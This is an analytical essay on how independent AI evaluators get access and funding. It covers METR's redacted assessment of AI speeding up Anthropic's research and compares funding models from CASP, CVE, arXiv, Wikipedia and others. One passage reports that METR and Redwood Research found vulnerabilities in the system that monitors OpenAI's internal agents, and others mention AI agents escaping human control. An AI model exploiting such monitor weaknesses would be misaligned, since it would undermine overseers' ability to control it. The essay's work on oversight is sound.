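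One case can't show how often developers tolerate criticism, and outsiders might never hear about an evaluator that a developer had dropped. METR treats its relationships with developers as potentially confidential. In its policy as of February 2026, it warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information, and it tells them to base any comment on a developer solely on public information. Developers would share little without such rules, but the rules make it hard for outsiders to notice when a relationship has worsened. They also mean that METR's staff won't privately disclose what a developer has removed from a report.

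### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next one faster, outsiders have less time to examine each one before its successor arrives.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs over eleven weeks. That is little more than half a year's work for one person. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of this data, which also includes measures from two stages of model training and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

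*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access Anthropic gave METR exceeded METR's expectations. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the main conclusion.

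The main evidence that METR could publish is a trend in scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a lower figure of 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

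METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though it stressed how uncertain this was. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

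METR's access also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup of more than two plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

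In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator without access could not have compared the two versions, and one that feared losing access would probably have kept quiet about the difference.

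As part of the inquiry, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through. METR had not reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Still, readers now have only Anthropic's word for how it divides its computing power.

METR also reported that the evaluator who had been in job talks with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. The review was a better safeguard than disclosure alone, but a reviewer can spot a weak argument more easily than a difficult question the evaluator didn't ask.

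### What readers can and cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed these gaps in a table, so readers know what was left out. It also admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts could have helped if they had been able to read it.

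Readers can examine the benchmark trend and argue that 1.4 is a better estimate than 1.9, but they can't see the other evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about two. They know even less about why METR credits AI with most of the speedup. METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

These gaps affect a dispute over whether Anthropic has met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the documents for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

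Cotra was on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Like any other reader, Cotra could see the conclusion that AI was the main cause but not METR's reasons for it. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, so a rate twice that of the period just before late 2025 might be less than twice the policy's baseline.

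The uncertainty grows when others build on METR's figure. Cotra used it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms. Cotra rounded that gain to between two and three, which implies researchers working four to nine times as fast. Cotra settled on about ten times, to allow for new ideas becoming harder to find.

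Under the same assumptions, before that last adjustment, an overall speedup of 1.3 would require researchers to work a little more than twice as fast, while a speedup of 3 would require them to work 16 to 25 times as fast. Both ends of METR's range would therefore fit the published evidence but describe very different companies. The redacted evidence might narrow the range, but the public can't use it.

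There are still reasons to give METR's judgment some weight. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. But these reasons to trust METR don't help a reader find a mistake in its reasoning.

Companies do not always redact heavily. In its study of four developers in February and March, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since a company has less to lose commercially from disclosing how its AI agents might escape control than from disclosing how it trains better models.

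### Evidence or verdicts

Six weeks before METR published the Anthropic assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Much of the discussion about embedded evaluators had assumed they would verify developers' safety claims. Cotra thought this was premature because the claims were too vague to prove or disprove, and there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, evaluators would be more useful if they investigated open questions and published what they found, as scientists do.

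Cotra expected three benefits. Developers would learn enough about each other's safety practices to copy the good ones, which they rarely do in private because sharing details with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from rapid progress, could help set safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient one.

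The last benefit is the most relevant to dependence on access. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't distinguish a careful finding of low risk from a favour to a company that might otherwise not invite the evaluator back. Publishing the evidence also protects honest evaluators, who can use it to answer that suspicion.

Cotra accepted that perfect transparency was impossible. In its report on the attack on Hugging Face, METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its code or the prompts it gave to AI models. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie. But Cotra thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators themselves, which was not true of the Anthropic assessment.

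Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argued that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster.

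If that is right, full publication could speed up the race that worries METR. But withholding details for this reason also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and only Anthropic and METR can see which details would help a rival. A description of a new training method clearly would, but a rough estimate of how much AI had sped up each stage of training might not help much. METR's public version also lacks that estimate.

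Cotra and Anthropic could both get much of what they want if more people read the full text in confidence. Brundage and colleagues would let the public see a redacted version while boards, executives and sometimes regulators received the whole report. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress obtain METR's full report and endorsed writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also read the evidence redacted from the public version and say publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions. This would cost far less than repeating the assessment, and would work best if the second evaluator had few personal ties to METR.

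### The terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on the terms such evaluators need.

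| What the open letter asks for | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|
| Full editorial control for evaluators | METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them |
| Several evaluators, free to explain where they disagree | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous |
| A time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories, and decides what belongs in them |
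| Protection from retaliation over unflattering findings | METR thinks criticising redactions could affect its future access |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |

Anthropic comes closest to the letter on access and furthest from it on redaction. The preset redaction categories may improve on the terms of the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. But they will do little to limit redaction if Anthropic alone decides what falls within them.

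The letter might not have prevented the November redactions either. Its signatories accept redactions that protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and Anthropic could argue that its training methods qualify. They don't say who should settle a disagreement. An outside arbitrator bound to secrecy could read the disputed passages and decide whether each redaction was necessary.

The signatories also want evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with a company's board. This would help when the public version is heavily redacted, because the directors could see the evidence and question the managers about it. However, directors answer to the company and may share its reasons for keeping a finding quiet.

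Retaliation is the hardest problem to solve by agreement. The letter mentions protection from lawsuits and secure funding, but METR already gets its money elsewhere, and Anthropic could retaliate by ending METR's access. Gyges argued that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract could, for example, guarantee access for two years and require Anthropic to publicly explain any early termination. That would still be weaker than a regulator's legal power to demand access, but a developer could agree to it without waiting for a new law. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

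OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with its four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. But it called the agreements a first phase, so the access may grow.

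METR's earlier work at OpenAI shows why continuing access is valuable. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified the patches, according to Bot Mutiny. An embedded evaluator could test the patches and look for new weaknesses as the system changed.

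### Levels of access and assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that the access an auditor needs depends on what it is trying to establish. Black-box access usually means that testers can only send a model questions and read its answers, while white-box access also lets them inspect its internal workings. Neither shows how the company behaves, so auditors also need documents and interviews.

| Access | What it allows | How a developer could withdraw it |
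|---|---|---|
| A public model, through the normal service | Tests any customer could run | By barring the host as a customer |
| An unreleased model | Tests before the public depends on it | By declining to share the next one |
| A model's internal workings | A search for causes of its behaviour | By closing access, unless the model is open-weight |
| Internal records and staff | Checks on the company's practices | By refusing requests or ending the visit |

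Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. This was the best that existing practice offered when the proposal appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all advanced AI. The second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole.

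The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out any deception by the audited company serious enough to matter. METR had unusually broad access to Anthropic's records but could not have ruled it out, because Anthropic could decline METR's requests and had supplied the scores for its own unreleased models.

The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how much the public can check. An auditor with complete access might reach the fourth level but publish only a single sentence. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets during an audit, such as letting only some of the team see sensitive material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. Each would reassure developers but leave fewer people able to notice an error. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their level of assurance. It would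 also help to state separately how much of the evidence readers can see.

Hosts that score only public models avoid most of the dependence on developers for access. The ARC Prize Foundation can pay to use a commercially available model, test it on its puzzles and publish a poor result without asking the developer. The developer could refuse to serve the foundation, but customers would notice if a leading model disappeared from a well-known benchmark. Developers of open-weight models can't refuse, because the host can run its own copy. Money usually matters more than access for these hosts, since they can run the tests they want if they can pay for them.

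Hosts that test only public models don't need developers' permission, but they see less, because the models a developer sells may lag behind those it uses internally. In the Anthropic assessment, adding newer internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and then returned to its old pace. The internal models' scores made a lasting acceleration look more likely, and no host could have learned those scores without Anthropic's consent.

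## Can a neutral host stay funded?

A host that tests only public models doesn't need developers' permission, but it still has to pay its staff. CASP, the contest in predicting protein structures, is the closest scientific parallel, because most of the methods it scores now use AI. It had run for 31 years when its main government grant ended in 2025, and the company behind its most famous winner paid to keep it running.

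### How CASP keeps its test blind

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can easily learn the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take years, according to Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. Every two years since 1994, CASP has asked researchers to predict shapes that nobody has yet published.

CASP's questions come from laboratories that have solved a structure or are about to. A laboratory can offer a structure to CASP directly or tick a box when depositing it in the Protein Data Bank, which then withholds it, currently for eight weeks. If CASP accepts the structure, it asks the laboratory to block public access to any information about it.

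CASP then posts the sequence. Automatic servers usually have 72 hours to send in a prediction, and teams that use human judgement have two weeks, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. In the 2026 round, CASP at first withheld the number of copies of each chain in a complex. It collected predictions, revealed the number and asked for predictions again.

CASP usually lets each team submit up to five models of a structure and discourages the same people from registering several groups, so every team gets about the same number of tries. On Arena, by contrast, Meta could test 27 variants while academic laboratories tested none.

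When the experimental structure is ready, a centre at the University of California, Davis, compares it with the predictions. The best-known measure, the Global Distance Test, averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, giving a score from 0 to 100 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Chen reports that scores generally ranged from the 30s to the 50s until 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold began scoring in the 90s.

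Outside scientists interpret CASP's results. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) describes the password-protected site where they see anonymised scores. They rank the "participating groups", as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* calls them, without knowing who they are. CASP's rules (2026) bar assessors from competing in the part of the contest they judge. CASP publishes every prediction and score, and a team that doesn't describe its method can't give a talk at the conference.

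Nobody can train a model on an unreleased structure, and the organisers can't alter a protein's shape to favour a method. But they do choose which proteins to include and which kinds of problem get their own category. Suppose a method scores 90 on ordinary proteins and 40 on antibodies bound to their targets. Its average is 80 if antibodies make up a fifth of the test, and 65 if they make up half.

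### The end of the federal grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the Davis centre through its institute for general medical sciences. The centre received $638,990 in the 2024 financial year, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, and the project period ended on 31 May 2025. *Science* and the health news site STAT reported that the centre's staff then received layoff notices, and that Google DeepMind afterwards made a one-time gift to cover about twelve months.

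CASP was cheap for its size. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 research groups from 22 countries made more than 128,000 submissions in the 2024 round. Two years of the grant cost about $1.28 million, or about $10 per submission.

The price was low because others donated the most expensive parts. Fifty-six groups of experimenters supplied the 101 structures in the 2024 test. The Protein Data Bank's managers have estimated that replacing an average structure costs about $100,000, so those structures would have cost roughly $10 million to produce, eight times what the grant paid over two years. CASP's organisers also wrote that the contest could not function without its outside assessors.

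Two drug companies, Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia, supplied CASP with data on more than 220 complexes, each a small molecule bound to one of four proteins. Drug companies use predictions of such structures, so they have reason to want an honest test. OpenAI was in a different position when it funded FrontierMath, because Epoch AI would be scoring OpenAI's own models.

An AI evaluator can't expect as much free help as CASP received. It usually has to write its own questions, pay for computing power, and hire people whom developers also want. CASP's yearly grant would cover less than 4% of METR's estimated payroll. CASP's low cost did not save it, however. A government cutting research spending may cancel a $640,000 grant as readily as a $20 million one, and a small host has fewer people who can look for new money.

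The 2026 paper *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* credits NIH support from 1994 to 2025 for CASP's continuity, and treats CASP's recent trouble as evidence of how fragile such projects are. Several contests that tested how well computers predict the binding of drug-like molecules had already shut down by 2022, including D3R, the best known. CASP revived that work by adding a category for it.

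### Who paid for the 2026 contest

CASP did hold its 2026 round. Teams submitted predictions until September, and the conference opened in Rome on 30 November. CASP set out to test immune complexes, RNA and other problems on which AI still does badly.

It is less clear who paid. A twelve-month gift made in the summer of 2025 would have run out in the summer of 2026, before the assessors had finished their work. CASP may have made the money last longer or found more. Its website still lists the NIH institute as its sponsor, which could mean that federal support has resumed or that the page is out of date. CASP could settle this by publishing a list of its funders with dates and amounts, as Epoch AI does for its larger donations.

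If Google DeepMind's gift matched the old grant, it equaled about one minute of 2024 revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet. That expense would be negligible for the donor, but the gift decided whether CASP's staff kept their jobs. A host that depends on a gift this much might try to please the donor even if the donor asked for nothing.

A single payment gives a donor less control than yearly payments, since the donor can't take back money the host has spent. But the donor can still have influence if the host hopes for a second gift. CASP's staff knew when the first would run out, and Google DeepMind was an obvious place to ask for more.

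### What changed after Google's gift

Nothing in the published rules suggests that Google DeepMind bought influence. CASP bars assessors from competing, and the wording on its current page is the same as in an older version that still gives the 2024 timetable. In both versions, CASP tells assessors to build on earlier criteria and, where possible, to score the results by the previous round's criteria too, which makes it harder to change the measures quietly in someone's favour.

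Both pages also list John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who helped create AlphaFold, on the scientific advisory board, so his seat probably predates the gift. It was still a conflict of interest, because he could advise a contest that scored his own system. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic.

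CASP did change its choice of problems, but in a way that was unlikely to help the donor advertise AlphaFold. It wrote in its call for proteins that the 2024 results suggested "a performance plateau" in some key areas. It replaced the general category for single proteins, where AlphaFold had done best, with one for difficult proteins and complexes. It also gave immune complexes their own category and described them as a major failure area for current AI methods.

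The organisers' account of the 2024 contest also reads as though they were free to criticise. They submitted it in October 2025, after the gift, and reported that progress seemed to have stalled. AlphaFold 3 came slightly behind the best team on single proteins and on protein complexes. AI methods were no better than traditional ones on RNA. AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every competing team at placing drug-like molecules, but roughly half of its answers were probably not accurate enough for chemists. The assessors had presented their findings before the gift, so the organisers could not easily have changed the ranking afterwards, though they could have softened the wording.

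Their disclosure was weaker. In the published paper, Kryshtafovych and colleagues named only the NIH grant as funding and declared no conflicts of interest. The funding statement was accurate, because the grant had paid for the 2024 round. But the paper compares a Google DeepMind system with its rivals, and Google DeepMind had just rescued the centre where two of the five organisers work. METR's test is whether an outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, the organisers should at least have mentioned the rescue.

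The first reports of the 2026 results don't suggest favouritism either. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, describe several first places for a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including in single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system combines several prediction engines and picks the best candidate. This account comes from the winners' side, so it may leave out the categories in which others did better.

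By then Google DeepMind had less reason to care who won. Scientific American reported in August that the company had dissolved its AlphaFold team, and that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said the company had wanted a problem where it could clearly show whether it had succeeded. Alphabet still has a commercial interest in the field through Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company built on AlphaFold's research, so CASP would have reason to limit how much money it takes from Google.

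Google also has little control over CASP's access to AlphaFold. It released the code for running AlphaFold 3 in 2024 and made the trained model available for academic research, so outside scientists can run it themselves. An AI evaluator that took an emergency gift from the developer of a closed model would depend on the same company for both money and access, so CASP's good record would be weaker evidence of how that evaluator would behave.

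### The CVE list and its single contract

CVE, a public list of software flaws, came even closer to shutting down. It gives each flaw a number so that software makers, security firms and customers know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, has managed the list since 1999. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, pays for it under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars that also covers related work.

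On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned CVE's board that the contract to run the vulnerability list would expire the next day. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment. The list has continued since, but security teams around the world had been relying on one agency's decision to renew.

Members of CVE's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the list and find a wider range of funders. The European Union also launched its own database of flaws in May 2025 to give Europe a fallback.

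A second list makes a collapse less damaging, but it can also make the first list less useful, because somebody has to keep a matching table if the two give the same flaw different numbers. Leaderboards suffer less from duplication, since buyers can learn something when two rankings of the same models differ. But when one leaderboard closes, its old scores can't be compared with anyone's new ones.

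Unlike most scoring hosts, MITRE doesn't have to do all the work itself, because more than 400 organisations, many of them software companies, can issue CVE numbers. This makes the list cheaper to run and would make it easier for someone else to take over. But it also lets companies decide how to record flaws in their own products, and a scoring host that saved money the same way would be letting developers score their own systems.

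### Asking the users to pay

TAIR, a gene database for thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists study, lost its main public funder more slowly. The US National Science Foundation phased out its grant, ending support in 2013. TAIR's staff set up a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging universities, companies and individual researchers for full access. Occasional visitors can still read a limited number of pages for free, and TAIR releases its data to everyone after a year.

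Subscriptions have supported TAIR for more than a decade. They spread the risk, since a database with 200 subscribers paying $5,000 each would lose only 0.5% of its $1 million income if one left. The subscribers are also the people who use the data, so TAIR stays in business by keeping it accurate.

The same approach would suit an AI host in one respect: scores go out of date within months, so companies choosing a model would pay for this week's results even if last year's were free. Artificial Analysis already earns some income from subscriptions. Releasing scores after a year would also let outsiders check them, but a small business or journalist who couldn't afford to subscribe would have to choose among current models without the host's help.

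If developers buy subscriptions, the host is also back to taking money from those it scores. Developers are likely to value fresh comparisons most, so a host could come to depend on their money even if it never charges for an evaluation. It could cap the share of its income that comes from developers, or charge them the same price as everyone else and sell them nothing extra.

FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genes, had much less time to adapt. A federal grant held at Harvard paid for most of it. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled large numbers of Harvard's grants in a dispute with the university, including the one for FlyBase, though nobody had found fault with the database. Staff at Harvard faced layoffs, and FlyBase asked the laboratories that used it to contribute money.

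An appeal for donations is quicker to arrange than a subscription, but users can ignore it and keep using the database. Suppose a database costs $2 million a year and 2,000 laboratories use it. Each owes $1,000 if they all pay, but $5,000 if only 400 do, and some of those 400 will wonder why they should pay for the other 1,600.

In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had cancelled Harvard's grants unlawfully. A favourable ruling months later is of limited use to a host without reserves, because staff who lost their jobs may already have taken others. FlyBase shares software with databases about mice, worms, fish and other laboratory organisms through the Alliance of Genome Resources. These partners could preserve much of its data, but they would still need people who know fly biology.

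### arXiv's mixed funding

arXiv, the archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, avoided relying on one funder by giving each of several a defined part. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991, and it moved to Cornell University in 2001. Cornell's plan for 2013 to 2017 expected it to cost an average of $826,000 a year, including overheads. At about 100,000 new papers a year, that was roughly $8 per paper.

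The plan divided the cash income as follows:

| Source | Planned cash per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation | $350,000 | 48% |
| Universities and laboratories that use arXiv | $300,000 | 41% |
| Cornell University | $75,000 | 10% |

Cornell also covered overheads, such as office space and administration. Member institutions paid between $1,500 and $3,000 a year, depending on how much their researchers used arXiv, and pledged support for five years at a time.

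Most of the Simons money was a matching grant of one dollar for every dollar that members paid, up to $300,000. arXiv therefore had a strong reason to recruit members, because losing $3,000 from one could cost it $6,000. The match also made the largest donor's share predictable. A donor that wants an AI evaluator to depend on it less could make the same offer and reduce its share each year as others join.

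arXiv has since grown and needed more money. In 2023 the Simons Foundation and the National Science Foundation together gave it more than $10 million, largely to modernise its ageing software. A mixture of funders on paper can still leave a host dependent on one or two of them when it has a large bill to pay.

arXiv has also been separating from Cornell to become a nonprofit of its own. A university can offer a host free administration, a respected name and help in a crisis, but the host also shares the university's troubles. In 2025 the federal government withheld more than $250 million from Cornell until the university reached a settlement that November. A host with its own board and bank account is better protected from that kind of dispute. It also has to pay for the lawyers, accountants and office space that the university used to provide.

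### Wikipedia's small donors

Wikipedia has the kind of funding a neutral host would probably choose, because it comes from so many small donors that none of them could change an article by threatening to stop giving. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, took in about $185 million in the year to June 2024 and spent about $178 million. Around eight million people donated, typically about $11 at a time.

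The foundation had net assets of about $272 million, enough to cover 18 months of spending if it could turn all of them into cash. A separate endowment held more than $140 million. The foundation also sells a faster data service to large companies, including Google, but this brings in only about 2% of its income.

A specialised host can't easily copy this. At $11 a gift, CASP would need about 58,000 gifts a year to replace its grant, and only 110 groups took part in its 2024 contest. If those groups shared the cost equally, each would pay about $5,800 a year. Some laboratories could afford that, but the fee would keep others out. All the money would also come from the groups CASP scores.

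METR would need about 1.6 million gifts of $11 to cover its estimated payroll. Wikipedia raises money by asking people while they are using it, but few people read METR's reports, even though many more have a stake in whether AI is safe than in how a protein folds. A popular leaderboard has better prospects. If it had five million visitors a year and 1% of them gave $11, it would raise $550,000. That would pay for a small staff to test models on fixed questions, but not for millions of free conversations with expensive models.

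An evaluator that relied on public donations might also find that frightening results raise more money than reassuring ones. Few small donors could tell a careful assessment of a model from an exaggerated one, whereas Wikipedia's donors can judge the product for themselves because they use it every day.

An endowment would free a host from yearly fundraising, but it has to be very large, because a charity that wants its endowment to last can usually spend only about 4% of it a year. At that rate, CASP would need $16 million to replace its grant, and METR would need nearly $440 million to cover its payroll. Even Wikimedia's endowment would pay for only about 3% of the foundation's yearly spending. A single wealthy donor could still endow a host as cheap to run as CASP, and would have no further hold over the host once others controlled the fund.

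### Reserves and replacements

The danger of relying on one funder depends on how much the host has saved. Suppose a host has enough savings to cover six months of its full budget, and it loses a funder that supplied half its income. The savings have to cover only the missing half, so they will last a year. In general, the number of months the savings will last is the number of months of full budget they could cover, divided by the lost funder's share of income.

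A host with enough savings to cover six months of expenses would have just over six months to replace lost income if it lost 96% of its income, and about three and a half years if it lost 14%.

| Host | Largest funder's share | Reserve | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP, early 2025 | One federal grant paid for its centre | A few months at most | Google DeepMind did, for about a year |
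| CVE, April 2025 | One federal contract paid for the list | One day's warning | The CVE Foundation or the EU's database |
| TAIR | Spread across subscribers | – | Anyone, using data a year old |
| FlyBase, early 2025 | Most of its income | – | Partner databases |
| arXiv, 2013–2017 plan | 48% of cash | – | Member institutions |
| Wikimedia Foundation, 2024 | Very small | About 18 months | Anyone, using its free text and software |
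| Epoch AI | 96% of disclosed donations | – | Other benchmark owners, for public questions |
| ARC Prize Foundation | 14% of disclosed gifts | – | Anyone, for its public puzzles |
| METR | Undisclosed | – | Other evaluators, if developers admit them |

A dash means that no current figure is available for that host. American nonprofits report their assets in their tax returns, but only after a long delay. Evaluators that already publish their donors could also publish how many months they could operate if their largest donor left. Arena has raised $450 million from investors since 2025, so it is in much less danger of running out of money soon, but its investors will eventually want a return.

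METR and Epoch AI would be hard to replace for different reasons. Another donor could take over Epoch's costs without anyone's permission, but it would need tens of millions of dollars. If METR closed, another evaluator would need both money and an invitation from each developer, and the developers could choose a more lenient evaluator.

A reserve also protects a host's independence while it is still open. CASP's staff had already received notice when Google DeepMind offered its gift, so they were in no position to negotiate terms or wait for a donor without a system in the contest. A year's reserve would have cost about $640,000. Grant-makers often dislike funding reserves, and many government grants don't allow it, so a host usually has to build its savings from gifts and fees. A donor who wants to protect a host from the companies it scores could do so cheaply by funding the first year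 of reserves.

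## Can a host be sold, closed or taken over?

A host with a full reserve can still fail the people who rely on it, because whoever controls it may sell it, close it or change its purpose. Arena went from a university project funded by gifts to a company with shareholders in about two years. Founders often promise that a project will stay open or independent, but that promise binds later owners and boards only if someone else can enforce it.

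### Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a public record of machine learning results. It linked research papers to their code and kept tables of the best scores on each benchmark, mostly as researchers had reported them. Coursera cites Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, as saying it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards.

The project joined Facebook's AI division in December 2019. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) still called it "a free community-driven resource", but the company, now Meta, owned a site that ranked its own models alongside its competitors'. There is no sign that Meta altered any scores. It kept the site running for more than five years, then shut it down in July 2025. As the owner, Meta could do this without asking the researchers who used the site or contributed to it.

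The data survived because Papers with Code had released it under a Creative Commons licence, which let anyone copy and adapt it if they gave credit and shared their version on the same terms. Papers with Code still keeps a public copy of its full dataset on GitHub. The last snapshot includes the papers, methods, datasets and scores, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code API* (2026). Users lost the live tables and the service that let other software query them, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code Shutdown record*. CodeSOTA offers a replacement, so it has an interest in stressing that loss.

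The history survived the closure, but someone had to resume updating it. In June 2026, almost a year after the closure, Niels (2026), a Hugging Face employee, announced a revival. AI agents extract scores from new papers and Niels checks them personally, so the new site started with a small number of prominent papers. One commenter, who claimed to have managed the original acquisition, was sad that Facebook had "let the original community resource rot".

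### The sale of .org

In 2002 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, won the right to run .org, the web address ending that many charities use. It set up another nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to do the work. In November 2019 it agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The sale would have made PIR a for-profit company.

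The Internet Society wanted an endowment of about $1 billion. Spending 4% of that a year would have given it $40 million, less than the $48 million it received from PIR in 2018. The endowment therefore appealed mainly because the society would no longer have depended on one registry.

PIR would have taken on $360 million of debt, nearly four times its yearly revenue of $95 million, to help pay for its own sale. At 7% interest, the debt would have cost it about $25 million a year. PIR could have covered that by ending its grants to the Internet Society, but it would have had less room to keep prices low if business went badly.

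The Internet Society could agree to the sale but couldn't complete it without ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. PIR's contracts required ICANN's written consent for any change of control, and ICANN could not withhold it unreasonably. At first ICANN seemed reluctant to intervene, and in December 2019 it said it "does not have the authority" to act, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*.

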